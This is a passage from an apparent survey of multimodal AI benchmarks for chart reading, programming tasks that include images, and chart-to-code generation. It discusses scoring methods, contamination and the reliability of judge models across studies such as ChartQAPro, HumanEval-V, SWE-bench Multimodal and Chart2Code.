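Step-by-step reasoning gave little or no help. When Zhang, Li and colleagues asked the models for it, GPT-4o's score fell from 21.7% to 20.9% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 66.3% to 60.7%. Written reasoning can help a model plan a calculation, but it doesn't correct a value that the model has misread.

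### Can a model answer without seeing the chart?

A model might also answer a chart question from memory or by guessing. Researchers can test for this by asking the question without the image. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave correct answers without visual input. This general finding doesn't show how much of a ChartQA score comes from such answers.

A model can probably answer some ChartQA questions without reading the chart. ChartQA's charts come from public websites, so a model may have seen the same figures in its training data. Some questions also have only a few plausible answers. An evaluator could measure the effect by running the benchmark with and without the images and reporting both scores.

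ChartBench partly guards against guessing. For many of its questions, the model has to judge a true statement and a false one that is identical except that it uses a different value from the same chart. The model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so answering "yes" every time scores zero, and tossing a coin for each statement scores 25% on average.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often models gave the same answer to both statements in a pair, which suggests that the models had not used the relevant information in the chart. GPT-4o did this for 26.0% of the pairs, and InternLM-XComposer2, the best open model in the study, did it for 41.8%.

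### What the 5% margin can hide

ChartQA's 5% margin is meant to allow for small reading errors, but it can also let an answer count as correct when the model read the wrong bar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the same margin to score value retrieval. In another of their examples, the correct answer was 0.411, but InternVL2 read a neighboring bar and answered 0.4. This counted as correct because it was less than 3% away.

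Years are a more serious problem. A grader that treats them as ordinary numbers accepts 1915 when the correct answer is 2015, so a model could ignore the chart, name any recent year and get full credit. How much this affects a ChartQA score depends on how many answers are years and how the grader handles them.

ChartQAPro avoids this problem by requiring exact matches for years. Xu and colleagues avoided it in ChartBench by leaving years and months out of the number questions.

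### Is ChartQA saturated?

By early 2025, ChartQA no longer clearly separated the leading models. In their ChartQAPro paper, Masry and colleagues list scores of 90.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 89.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 87.2% for Gemini. Claude's one-point lead over Qwen is about 25 questions, which could easily be chance.

Differences in how researchers run the test can affect a model's ChartQA score. ChartBench lists a score of 85.7% for GPT-4o, but Wang, Wang and colleagues report 77.5%. The prompts or the method of extracting the final answer may account for the gap.

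Models also have more room to improve on ChartQA's human-written questions than on its machine-generated ones, where scores are already close to the ceiling. In the tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 94.8% on the machine-generated questions but 77.4% on the human-written ones, for an average of 86.1%. Ambiguous questions in the human-written half may keep any model from reaching 100% on it.

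### CharXiv and ChartQAPro

Researchers have responded to the high ChartQA scores by building harder benchmarks. CharXiv, from 2024, uses 2,323 charts from scientific papers. It has descriptive questions about a chart's basic features and reasoning questions that require the model to combine information. Models did much worse on the reasoning questions in the first results, which *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* reproduces. GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the descriptive questions and 47.1% on the reasoning questions, while people scored 92.1% and 80.5%.

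Much smaller models soon came close to that early reasoning score. In 2025, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to estimate values from unannotated charts. It scored 43.4% on CharXiv's reasoning questions.

CharXiv's charts all come from scientific papers, so they cover a limited range of styles and subjects. Masry and colleagues built ChartQAPro to add variety, using 1,341 images from 157 websites. A third of the images are infographics or dashboards, which combine several charts and figures on one screen. The 1,948 questions include follow-up questions in a conversation, claims to check, and questions about what would happen if the data changed. Some questions can't be answered from the chart, and the model has to recognize this.

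The team wrote a first set of questions by hand and used GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to generate more. They then removed questions that were too simple, such as those that only required looking up a value.

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 37.7% when it had to answer directly, while the human score was 85.0%. The human score is only a rough guide because it comes from one graduate student, who answered 50 questions of each of five types. It is also a simple average across the types, whereas the models' scores give more weight to types with more questions. Weighting the student's score the same way would lower it to about 83.9%, which barely changes the gap.

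Reasoning step by step helped the proprietary models on ChartQAPro, unlike on CRBench. Claude Sonnet 3.5's score rose from 43.6% to 55.8%, the best of the first results. When the models wrote a Python program to work out the answer instead, Claude scored 48.1% and GPT-4o scored 40.5%. Python can do the arithmetic correctly, but it can't correct a value that the model misread. Masry and colleagues examined 150 answers and found that such misreadings were the main problem for the proprietary models.

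Claude scored 90.5% on ChartQA but only 55.8% on ChartQAPro. This drop doesn't measure chart reading alone, because the two benchmarks have different images, questions and scoring rules. Complicated layouts don't seem to explain the drop, since Claude scored lower on ordinary charts (54.6%) than on dashboards (57.4%) or infographics (59.3%). Harder questions and charts without printed values are more likely causes.

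Masry and colleagues also argue that open models had only appeared to catch up with proprietary ones. Their evidence for this is weaker because it compares different open models on the two benchmarks. The one that scored 89.5% on ChartQA was Qwen2.5-VL, but the best open model in their ChartQAPro tests was the older Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, which scored 37.2%.

### Giving a model tools to measure the chart

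Kaur and colleagues at J.P. Morgan built ChartAgent, which gives GPT-4o software tools for measuring exact values on unannotated charts, much as a person might use a ruler. ChartAgent is an agent, meaning that the model works in repeated steps, using tools and receiving their results.

GPT-4o first identifies the type of chart and checks whether it has printed values. If the values are printed, or the question doesn't need a precise number, the model answers directly. Otherwise, it chooses a tool for each step. One tool separates the slices of a pie chart, for example, while others find the marks on an axis, measure a bar or convert a position into a value. The tools return pictures of their results, such as a chart with the detected slices colored in. The model inspects these pictures and can try again with different settings if something looks wrong. It has up to 15 rounds, and if the tools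 fail, it answers from its own reading of the chart.

With these tools, GPT-4o's accuracy on ChartBench's unannotated charts rose from 36.2% to 60.8%. Accuracy improved most on charts that are simple to measure. On ring charts, where the software can compare the areas of the segments, it rose from 32% to 94%. Accuracy on radar charts did not change.

General image tools, such as cropping and zooming, helped much less. Kaur and colleagues compared ChartAgent with two agents that also used GPT-4o, one without tools and one with general tools. ChartAgent's overall accuracy was 32.6 points higher than the first agent's and 30.0 points higher than the second's, so the general tools added only 2.6 points. A closer view may make small text easier to read, but the model still has to estimate the value itself.

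The benefit also varied between benchmarks. On unannotated charts from ChartX, another chart benchmark, ChartAgent raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 39.4% to 44.2%. The tools may suit ChartBench's charts particularly well, but ChartAgent still beat GPT-5, the next best model, by 10.5 points on a new set of charts that the team assembled to reduce the risk of contamination.

The system that Wang, Wang and colleagues tested in December 2025 is also called ChartAgent, but it is a separate project built on Qwen3-VL. Its tools likewise detect and measure parts of the chart. The researchers describe the choice of tool as a trade-off between information and cost. At each step, the system should pick the tool with the highest value of

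expected information gain − λ × cost

The expected information gain is how much the tool's result should reduce uncertainty about the answer on average, and λ sets how much the cost matters. The system stops when no tool is worth its cost or the budget runs out. On a subset of ChartBench, this rule reduced the average number of tool calls from 8.4 to 6.1, while accuracy rose slightly from 77.9% to 78.6%.

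This second ChartAgent improved Qwen3-VL's scores by less than the J.P. Morgan system improved GPT-4o's. On ChartBench's number questions, the tools added 4.7 points for a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters and 1.8 points for one with 235 billion. The larger model already scored 71.5% without them, so it had less room to improve. On ChartQA, the tools raised the larger model's score from 86.1% to 89.6%, and most of the improvement came from the human-written questions.

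When a model answers chart questions without tools, its score depends on how well it reads, estimates and calculates. If it can use tools, the model has to choose a suitable one and notice bad results, while the software does much of the estimation. The combined score is more useful to someone who will use the same tools, but it cannot be compared fairly with the score of a model that had to estimate every value by itself.

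## What happens when part of a programming task is given as a picture?

A model that writes good code from text can do much worse when part of the task is in a picture, but the size of the drop depends on the picture. GPT-4o solved 93.9% of HumanEval's problems when researchers redrew them as flowcharts. It solved only 27.7% of another set of short problems that required it to work out a rule from a diagram.

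Programmers often work from screenshots, sketches and diagrams. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond NL2Code* that an image can convey a layout or structure that is hard to put into words. Several benchmarks therefore grade code as HumanEval does but move some of the instructions into an image. The image shows what the program should do, unlike in tests where a model writes code to redraw a chart.

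### Pictures that a model can ignore

Adding images to a programming test doesn't guarantee that a model needs them. Li, Tian and colleagues built MMCode in 2024 from programming contest problems that include pictures. *CODE-VISION* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 17.0% of MMCode with the pictures and 14.8% without them. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the pictures (5.0%) than without them (5.7%).

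Contest problems usually come with a full written description, and the pictures only illustrate it. In one MMCode problem, two friends take turns giving each other candy, always one piece more than the last gift, and the program must determine who runs out first. The pictures show the exchanges for two sample inputs, but the text states the rule. MMCode's low scores are therefore better evidence of how hard contest programming is than of how well models interpret images.

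### How HumanEval-V makes the picture necessary

In *HumanEval-V*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to write tasks that no model could solve from the text alone. They started with MMCode's contest problems and posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Fewer than 5% of the contest problems they looked at were suitable. For example, they rejected one about stacking books because the text gave the rules and the picture only showed one possible stack.

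The team then wrote new tasks based on the ideas in the remaining problems. For example, one Stack Overflow user wanted to draw a parallelogram through four points. In the new task based on this question, the picture shows how lines connect the points of a five-pointed star, and the function must decide whether a line should connect two given points. The team drew the new diagrams themselves, kept the text to a function signature with brief instructions, and avoided complicated programming. The reference solutions are about as complex as HumanEval's.

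HumanEval-V grew from 108 tasks in its first version to 253 in the current one, which has 100 original tasks and 153 variations on them. GPT-4o suggested changes, such as a six-pointed star instead of a five-pointed one, and people wrote and drew the resulting tasks. Four programmers checked the set by solving one another's tasks. Each task has at least five tests, and most have ten.

Another task shows how much the picture has to convey. It began as a contest problem about shrinking a grid by a factor k, which the program received as an input. Zhang, Wu and colleagues removed k, so the model has to work out from examples in the diagram that each two-by-two block becomes one number. It also has to work out which number, such as the smallest in the block. An invented example with that rule would look like this:

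```
4 7 | 3 9
5 6 | 8 2          4 2
----+----   --->   1 5
1 8 | 6 5
9 4 | 7 7
```

A model that applied the wrong rule and kept the top-left number of each block would return 4, 3, 1, 6 and fail, even though it had read every number correctly. The program takes only a few lines once the rule is clear.

HumanEval-V divides its tasks roughly evenly among six types. A program may have to group and combine data (aggregation), check data against a rule (validation), continue a pattern (expansion), reorder items (rearrangement), repeat an operation (iteration) or apply an unfamiliar calculation (computation).

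### How well did models do on HumanEval-V?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested 22 models in four ways. In the first three, the model wrote the code directly, reasoned step by step before writing it, or described the diagram in words and then wrote code from that description. In the fourth, the model described the diagram and GPT-4o wrote the code from the description, so that weak programming skills would matter less. The table shows pass@1 for five of the models.

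| Model | Code directly | Reasoning first | Own description first | GPT-4o codes from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 36.8% | 33.2% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 27.7% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.3% | 22.9% | 28.5% | 26.9% |
| Pixtral 124B (open) | 12.6% | 16.6% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (open) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

The small Qwen model did better when GPT-4o wrote the code, but it still solved only about one task in sixteen, so most of its difficulty came before the programming step. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, reached 40.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct program for 74.3% of the tasks in a hundred attempts at each.

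The standard error of Claude's 36.8% is about 3 percentage points, or about 4.4 if results on variations of the same task are as closely correlated as in Qiu's mathematics problems. Either way, the models score far lower than they do on HumanEval.

Scores on programming tasks that include a picture are hard to predict from tests with short answers. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored 92.3% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, while GPT-4o scored 84.9%. On HumanEval-V, with three attempts per task and GPT-4o writing the code, Llama solved 11.0% and GPT-4o solved 40.5%.

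*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) cites a HumanEval score of 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later release of that model scored 36.8% on HumanEval-V, 55 points lower. Poor vision may not explain the whole difference, because HumanEval-V's problems might also be harder to program, and contamination might have raised the HumanEval score.

### Is the difficulty in the picture or in the code?

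Zhang, Wu and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing each diagram with a human-written description. This is a form of oracle reading, a diagnostic that gives the model the correct content of an image as text, so that only later steps can fail. GPT-4o's pass@3 was 40.5% when it had to describe the diagrams itself and 96.5% when it was given the human-written descriptions.

Both conditions used the same problems and tests, and the problems were equally new to the model, so neither difficult programming nor a lack of memorized answers can explain most of GPT-4o's failures. When the researchers removed the diagrams and put nothing in their place, none of the five proprietary models in the main comparison solved a single task, which confirms that the pictures are necessary.

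However, the human descriptions restated the problem and explained the patterns as well as listing the visual facts. If a description of the grid task states that each block becomes its smallest number, the person who wrote it has already done the reasoning. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could write the code once it was given the rule, but does not show whether it had misread the diagram or read it correctly and missed the rule.

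Other evidence suggests that the models miss rules shown in the pictures. GPT-4o graded the models' descriptions on a scale from 1 to 3, and its own descriptions averaged 2.8 for identifying basic elements but 1.6 for understanding patterns and operations. I would not put much weight on these grades, because GPT-4o was grading its own work and the grades barely differed between tasks it solved and tasks it failed.

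The models had particular trouble with spirals, circular arrangements, and shapes that move or stack. Their failures had little to do with how complex the reference code was or how long a description the diagram needed, two rough measures of how hard a task is for people.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 55.3% after four rounds of feedback, in which it could see which tests its program had failed and try again. Zhang, Wu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the corrections to a better understanding of the diagram and task. But the model also saw the input and correct output for each failed test, which gave it another example of the rule in text form. Some of the improvement may have come from those examples rather than from a second look at the picture.

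### HumanEval's problems as flowcharts

Wang, Zhou and colleagues released CODE-VISION in February 2025. To build it, they turned all 164 HumanEval problems into flowcharts and added 149 algorithm problems and 125 mathematics problems, mostly from the programming practice site LeetCode. They call the HumanEval part "HumanEval-V", but it is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

GPT-4o wrote each flowchart from the problem and a correct solution, in a text notation called Mermaid. Software converted the notation into a picture, and the researchers checked the result by hand. For a function that returns the largest of three numbers, the flowchart shows a test of whether A is greater than B, then a comparison of the larger number with C. The model being tested receives this picture and the first line of the function, and has to write the rest.

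On the HumanEval flowcharts, GPT-4o scored 93.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.3%. The best open model, Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters, scored 40.9%. Claude's score is about ten points below the 92% that Yang and colleagues cite for the original text problems, though differences in prompts could account for some of the gap.

These flowcharts are much easier for a strong model than HumanEval-V's diagrams because they spell out the solution step by step, mostly in words. The model has to read the boxes and follow the arrows, but it doesn't have to discover a rule.

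Wang, Zhou and colleagues also gave models the Mermaid text instead of the picture. On the algorithm problems, GPT-4o solved 131 of 149 from the pictures and 128 from the text, so using pictures did not measurably lower its score. Weaker models did better with the text. Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters rose from 8.9% to 28.9% on the easy problems. The results support the paper's conclusion, that multimodal models struggle with visually complex logic, mainly for the weaker models.

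The abstract's comparison of GPT-4o with the best open model on hard problems mixes two subjects. GPT-4o's 79.3% is for algorithms, while the open model's 15% is for mathematics. GPT-4o scored 77.5% on hard mathematics problems, and every open model scored zero on hard algorithm problems.

### What kinds of errors did the models make?

When a program failed, Wang, Zhou and colleagues recorded the type of error. An assertion error means the program ran but returned a wrong result. A syntax error means Python couldn't run the program at all, for example because of a missing bracket.

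Assertion errors, in which the code ran but gave wrong results, made up 85% to 92% of the proprietary models' failures, depending on the subset, and 72% to 79% of the open models' failures. Another 7% to 10% of the open models' failures were syntax errors, so open models had more trouble writing valid code than proprietary models did.

An assertion error doesn't show why the result was wrong. The model may have misread an arrow in the diagram, skipped a box or made a mistake in the code. In one case, the open model MiniCPM-V left out two steps of a flowchart.

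Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model followed the flowchart either. On the same problem, the larger Llama model produced a correct solution with a different method from the one in the picture. It may have inferred the flowchart's purpose, or it may have recognized a familiar problem. Recognition could also explain why GPT-4o solved 24.8% of the algorithm problems without any flowchart, since many LeetCode problems are well known.

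### Fixing real software from screenshots

SWE-bench Multimodal tests whether a model can fix problems in existing software when the problem report includes an image. It extends SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that users reported on GitHub. The model receives the report and the project's code, and has to change the code. A task counts as solved only if the tests for the reported problem pass and the tests for features that already worked still pass.

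The original SWE-bench uses only Python projects, and just 5.6% of its tasks contain an image. Yang and colleagues chose 17 JavaScript projects with a visual side, such as tools for maps, diagrams and web pages. They searched about 135,000 proposed code changes and found 1,478 candidates with an image or video in the report or tests. After they had set up the software and removed unreliable tests and impossible tasks, 619 remained. (The abstract gives 617, a discrepancy that *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) also notes.)

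These tasks are far larger than HumanEval's. The typical project has about 549,000 lines of code, and the typical fix changes 27 lines in two files. Yang and colleagues estimated that 44% of the tasks would take a developer more than an hour. Nearly half of the images are screenshots of websites, and many others show code, diagrams or error messages. Some reports include one picture of the faulty page and another of how it should look.

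The best systems in 2024 solved 12.2% of the 517 test tasks. They used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent, software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands. At the time, the best system on a text-based subset of SWE-bench solved 43%.

Some of that gap came from the software around the models. A system called Agentless first looks for the faulty code with a tool designed for Python, and it solved none of the development tasks until the researchers spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript replacement for that tool. It then solved only 6.2% of the test set. In one case it missed a faulty component because of how the JavaScript code defined it, although GPT-4o found the component when given the raw code. Agentless's low score is therefore partly due to trouble handling JavaScript, which has nothing to do with images.

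### How far has the gap closed?

By July 2026, the best reported score had risen to 59.4%, Claude Opus 5's average over five trials in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Three months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 59.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 27.1%, according to *swe bench*, a web summary of Anthropic's results. Mythos Preview's individual trials ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, so its score is effectively the same as Opus 5's.

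Anthropic ran these tests with its own software, so the results can't be compared exactly with those from 2024. Better tools can raise a score considerably even with an older model. The system described in *VisualRepair* (2026) uses o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, and solves 196 of the 517 test tasks, or 37.9%. It chooses tools to suit the type of image, including one that extracts the important frames from an animation. It solved 75.9% of the tasks from a diagram editor whose users often report problems with animations, but only 21.1% of those from a library of web page components.

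Scores on text-based tasks have risen too, so the gap in percentage points has hardly changed. In 2024 it was 31 points, with scores of 43% on text-based tasks and 12.2% on multimodal ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python tasks that engineers confirmed were solvable, which is 37 points above its multimodal score. It scored 89.5% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, so unfamiliarity with languages other than Python is unlikely to explain most of the current gap.

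The images may explain some of it, but the projects and tests also differ. In 69 of the SWE-bench Multimodal tasks, the tests compare screenshots pixel by pixel, so they could reject a reasonable fix that looks slightly different from the original developer's.

### Which comparisons isolate the effect of the picture?

The clearest comparisons keep the task the same and change only how the model receives the information. Removing the picture shows whether the model needs it. Replacing the picture with equivalent text shows how much worse the model does when it has to interpret an image. The table gives GPT-4o's results under these conditions.

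| Benchmark | No picture | Picture | Same information as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCode | 14.8% | 17.0% | Not reported |
| HumanEval-V (three attempts) | 0% | 40.5% | 96.5% |
| CODE-VISION algorithm problems | 24.8% | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal development tasks | 8.0% | 11.0% | Not reported |

Only HumanEval-V shows a large drop in scores from having to interpret the picture. On SWE-bench Multimodal, GPT-4o solved about three more tasks in a hundred with the images than without them, which could be chance. Human reviewers had judged the images necessary for 83.5% of the tasks whose issue reports included them. On the development tasks in that group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 17.6% to 8.8% without images, but the difference is fewer than ten tasks.

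Removing the images can't show how many of the remaining failures came from misreading them. A model that misunderstands a screenshot fails with or without it, and so does a model that understands the screenshot but can't find the faulty code. Researchers could separate the two causes by having people describe each screenshot in words and rerunning the tasks with those descriptions.

To test for contamination, Yang and colleagues grouped the tasks by when developers fixed the original problem. GPT-4o did better on problems fixed after its training data ended, so there was no sign that memorized solutions had raised its score. This result doesn't carry over to the 2026 models, whose training data is much more recent and may include the published fixes.

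Newer benchmarks use some of these controls from the start. Visual SWE-bench has only 133 tasks because its developers removed those with unnecessary images or inadequate descriptions. *MM-IssueLoc* (2026) runs each task with and without its images and checks only whether the model finds the right file and function, so a model that understands the screenshot but writes a bad fix still gets credit for locating the problem.

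## What happens when a model must write a program that redraws a chart?

Leading models can nearly always write a program that runs and draws a chart, but the chart may not match the original. In *From Charts to Code*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 3 Pro to reproduce charts from pictures alone. 97.5% of its programs ran, but a judge model (one that grades another model's work) gave the resulting pictures an average score of 45 out of 100.

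In a chart-to-code task, the model sees a picture of a chart and writes a program that redraws it, usually in Python with the plotting library Matplotlib. The evaluator runs the program and compares the new chart with the original. ChartQA requires no code, and a question may depend on only one or two values, whereas a chart-to-code program needs every value, label and color. The model has to estimate any values the chart doesn't print.

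### How ChartMimic scores a redrawn chart

*ChartMimic* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind, designed to combine the chart reading that ChartQA tests with the code writing that HumanEval tests. Its 4,800 tasks cover 22 types of chart, whereas ChartQA has three types. In half of the tasks, the model writes code to reproduce a chart from its picture. In the other half, it also receives new data as text and must plot them in the original chart's style.

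Scoring begins by running the program, and a program that fails to run gets zero for everything. On the reproduction tasks, 93.2% of GPT-4o's programs ran without error, whether or not the charts were right. This percentage is called the valid code rate, and it was below 75% for most of the open models.

Software then records four things as the program draws: the text, the arrangement of the panels, the plotting functions (which indicate the type of chart) and the colors. It compares each record with that of a reference program and calculates an F1 score. This combines precision P, the share of items in the new chart that are correct, with recall R, the share of the original's items that the new chart contains:

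F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the original chart has ten pieces of text and the new chart has eight, six of which match, precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 0.67. Similar colors earn partial credit, because exact matching gave very low scores even when the colors differed only slightly.

Finally, GPT-4o compares the two pictures and awards up to 100 points. Chart type, text, data and style are worth 20 points each, and layout and clarity are worth 10 each. The overall ChartMimic score is the average of the judge's score and the mean of the four F1 scores.

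GPT-4o scored 81.2 on reproduction and 83.2 when it received the data as text. The best open model, InternVL2 with 76 billion parameters, scored 58.5 and 64.7. GPT-4o graded its own charts, but it also led on the four recorded features, so its first place didn't depend on its own grading. When it could view its chart and revise the program, its reproduction score rose to 84.8. An InternVL2 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 36.6 to 31.1 when it did the same.

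### A chart that looks right but has the wrong data

Suppose a bar chart without printed values shows sales in four regions, and a model's program swaps two of them:

| | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | 40 | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Redrawn chart | 40 | 44 | 36 | 30 |

The title, labels, colors and layout are all correct, and the axis is the same because the tallest bar is still 44. The chart now shows South as the leading region instead of East, which is easy to miss at a glance.

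The program runs, so it passes the first check. It also gets full marks for text, layout, chart type and color, because ChartMimic's software doesn't record the data values. Only the judge can catch the mistake, and data are worth 20 of its 100 points. The overall score is 100 if the judge misses the swap, and still (100 + 80)/2, or 90, if it gives no points for data and full marks for everything else.

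In *ChartAnchor*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of error. They list ChartMimic as lacking a proper data check, along with Plot2Code, another early benchmark, which has 132 charts and also relies on comparing text and pictures. Their own benchmark uses software to read the data back out of the finished chart and turn each point into a record, such as "sales, South, 44". The matching record from the original chart is "sales, South, 36", so the comparison reveals the swap, which makes two of the four records wrong.

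*RealChart2Code* (2026) describes another approach, which compares how the two programs handle the data. This would also catch the swap, but a strict comparison of code could reject a program that handles the data differently and still plots the right values. Reading the values from the finished chart avoids that problem.

*Omni-I2C* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 1,080 images, including charts, web pages, diagrams and chemical structures. For most images, a judge model checks the generated code against two lists, one of the main parts the program needs and one of exact details such as coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 57.8% of the main parts right but only 39.9% of the details, while the images its code drew scored 71.0 out of 100. Some wrong details, such as a slight change in the range of plotted points, are very hard to see. But a list of details has to specify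 which value belongs to which bar, because the chart with 36 and 44 swapped would pass a check that only required both numbers to appear in the program.

In their June 2026 survey of multimodal code generation, Zhao and colleagues call visual fidelity "only the first layer of correctness". A chart can look plausible and still have wrong values, misleading axes or data in the wrong groups. Visual similarity rules out some errors, such as a missing panel, but it is weak evidence that the data are correct. Developers who reward a model mainly for visual similarity during training may teach it to draw convincing charts with wrong numbers. The survey recommends separate scores for appearance, data accuracy, execution and design. In the sales example, where the overall score was 90, a separate data score would show the error.

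### Reproducing, editing and plotting long tables

Tang and colleagues built Chart2Code, released in October 2025, partly because they considered ChartMimic and Plot2Code close to saturation. GPT-4o had already averaged 82.2 on ChartMimic in 2024, though it still had room to improve on the hardest charts, where it scored 74.8 on reproduction, compared with 86.5 on the easiest. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so ChartMimic is probably much less useful for telling today's best models apart.

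Chart2Code has three levels:

- **Level 1** has 863 reproduction tasks. Some provide only a picture, while others also supply data to plot in the same style.
- **Level 2** has 1,010 editing tasks. The model might have to change the type of chart, add a trend line or calculate a correlation from the data.
- **Level 3** has 313 tasks that turn long tables into charts. The spreadsheets average about 2,600 lines, and the longest has more than 30,000.

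Software inspects eight features of each finished chart, including its data, and combines them into a code score. GPT-5-mini compares the pictures and gives a separate picture score. The table shows results for two of the models. Its Level 1 results cover only the tasks that provide a picture and nothing else.

| Task | Model | Valid code rate | Code score | Picture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 78.7 | 45.4 |
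| Reproduction | GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 79.9 | 43.7 |
| Editing | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 70.8 | 33.4 |
| Editing | GPT-5.2 | 96.0% | 70.9 | 33.0 |
| Long tables | Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 74.3 | 36.0 |
| Long tables | GPT-5.2 | 20.1% | 62.0 | 16.3 |

(The paper's abstract credits GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro's editing results, but their picture scores are less than half a point apart.)

The code and picture scores must leave out programs that failed to run, because Gemini 3 Pro has a code score of 74.3 on long tables even though only 30% of its programs ran. If failures counted as zero, as they do in ChartMimic, Gemini 3 Pro's picture score would be about 44 for reproduction, 32 for editing and 11 for long tables.

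Tang and colleagues attribute the low valid code rates on long tables mainly to tables that exceeded the models' input limits, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the models read charts or write plotting code. An agent that could open the spreadsheet with a program wouldn't need to read every row.

Tang and colleagues also conclude from the gap between code and picture scores that good code doesn't guarantee a faithful chart. That is true, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two scores use different scales. A strict judge might give 45 points to a chart that most people would find acceptable. Comparisons on the same scale are more informative. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's picture score was 12 points lower for editing than for reproduction, although its programs ran equally often in both tasks.

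### Charts that respond to the user

Many charts on web pages are interactive. Pointing at a bar may display its value, and clicking a name in the legend may hide a line. *ICHART2CODE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a redrawn heatmap, a grid of colored cells, that closely resembles the original but shows the wrong label when the user points at a cell. Comparing the two charts without interacting with them can't reveal this error.

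The IChart2Code benchmark has 377 tasks. The model receives a screenshot, the data and a written list of interactions, and must write a working web page. The evaluation software first checks that the page loads and displays a chart without serious errors. If it doesn't, the model scores zero. Otherwise, the software performs the listed interactions in a browser, and a judge model checks whether the page meets each of about 28 specific requirements.

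The researchers tested relatively small or inexpensive models, so the results don't represent the best available models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met 76.6% of the requirements for data, 59.4% for initial appearance and 78.4% for interaction. The open Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters met 35.4%, 24.7% and 31.3%, partly because only 58.4% of its pages passed the first check. The models were given the data in files, so misreading values from the picture can't explain most of the data errors. They had to load the data correctly and connect them to the right parts of the chart.

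Testing the chart in a browser helped some models fix their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues added a second agent that tried out the chart and reported problems to the agent writing the code. GPT-5.4 mini's interaction score rose from 63.1% to 74.9%, compared with 68.1% when the model only criticized and revised its own work. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.9%.

*Beyond Static Charts* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ChartInt, a set of 2,779 tasks, 375 of them interactive. Instead of moving a mouse, the software sends a command to ECharts, the charting library that the programs use, for example to display the label for the first data point. The software then takes a picture of the result, which GPT-4o compares with the correct version.

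Gemini 3 Pro's average data score was 4.69 out of 5 when it reproduced static charts but 3.57 on the interactive tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell from 4.77 to 3.77. The models often produced a label box but put the wrong value in it. Bian and colleagues argue that models reproduce the data less accurately because they must also program the interactions.

Other explanations are possible. A label displays an exact value, so it may expose errors that were already in the static chart but too small to see. The command also selects a data point by its position in the program. If a model stores the same data in a different order, its chart may display a correct label for the wrong point. Bian and colleagues recommend selecting points by name in such cases.

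Sending a command also doesn't prove that the chart would respond to a real user. IChart2Code tests this more directly by performing the action in a browser.

In other ChartInt tasks, a correct picture can hide a fault in the program. In one type, the model has to write a program that loads a chart's data from a file. A program with the same numbers typed into the code would draw an identical chart, but the chart wouldn't change when someone updated the file. An evaluator has to inspect the code or change the file to detect the fault.

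### How reliable are the judges?

Zhang and colleagues compared 5,790 of their judge model's decisions with human decisions. When the judge said that a chart met a requirement, people disagreed about 6% of the time if the requirement concerned the chart's initial appearance and 23% of the time if it concerned the data. The judge was too lenient most often on the data, and a visual comparison is also most likely to miss errors there.

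Specific requirements still made the judge much more accurate. Its data scores differed from the human scores by an average of 6.6 points out of 100 when it decided on each requirement separately, compared with 16.8 points when it gave one overall score for data.

A model's picture score can also change with the judge and the judge's instructions, even if the model's charts stay the same. Zhou and colleagues asked people to rank three models' versions of the same image, then compared those rankings with the rankings from several judges. With Chart2Code's instructions, GPT-4.1 ordered about 86% of pairs the same way people did, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did so for about 79%. With Omni-I2C's instructions, GPT-4.1 matched people on about 92%. (These percentages are converted from the published rank correlations and ignore ties.)

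Agreement with human ratings is limited evidence that a measure catches errors in redrawn charts. In the ChartMimic study, people rated how similar 1,200 redrawn charts were to the originals. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with GPT-4o's scores, 0.77 with the average of the four recorded features, and 0.53 with scores from CLIP, a general-purpose model for comparing images. Because people were rating similarity, a measure can predict their ratings well and still miss two swapped bars, especially if the people missed them too.

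### Many programs can draw the same chart

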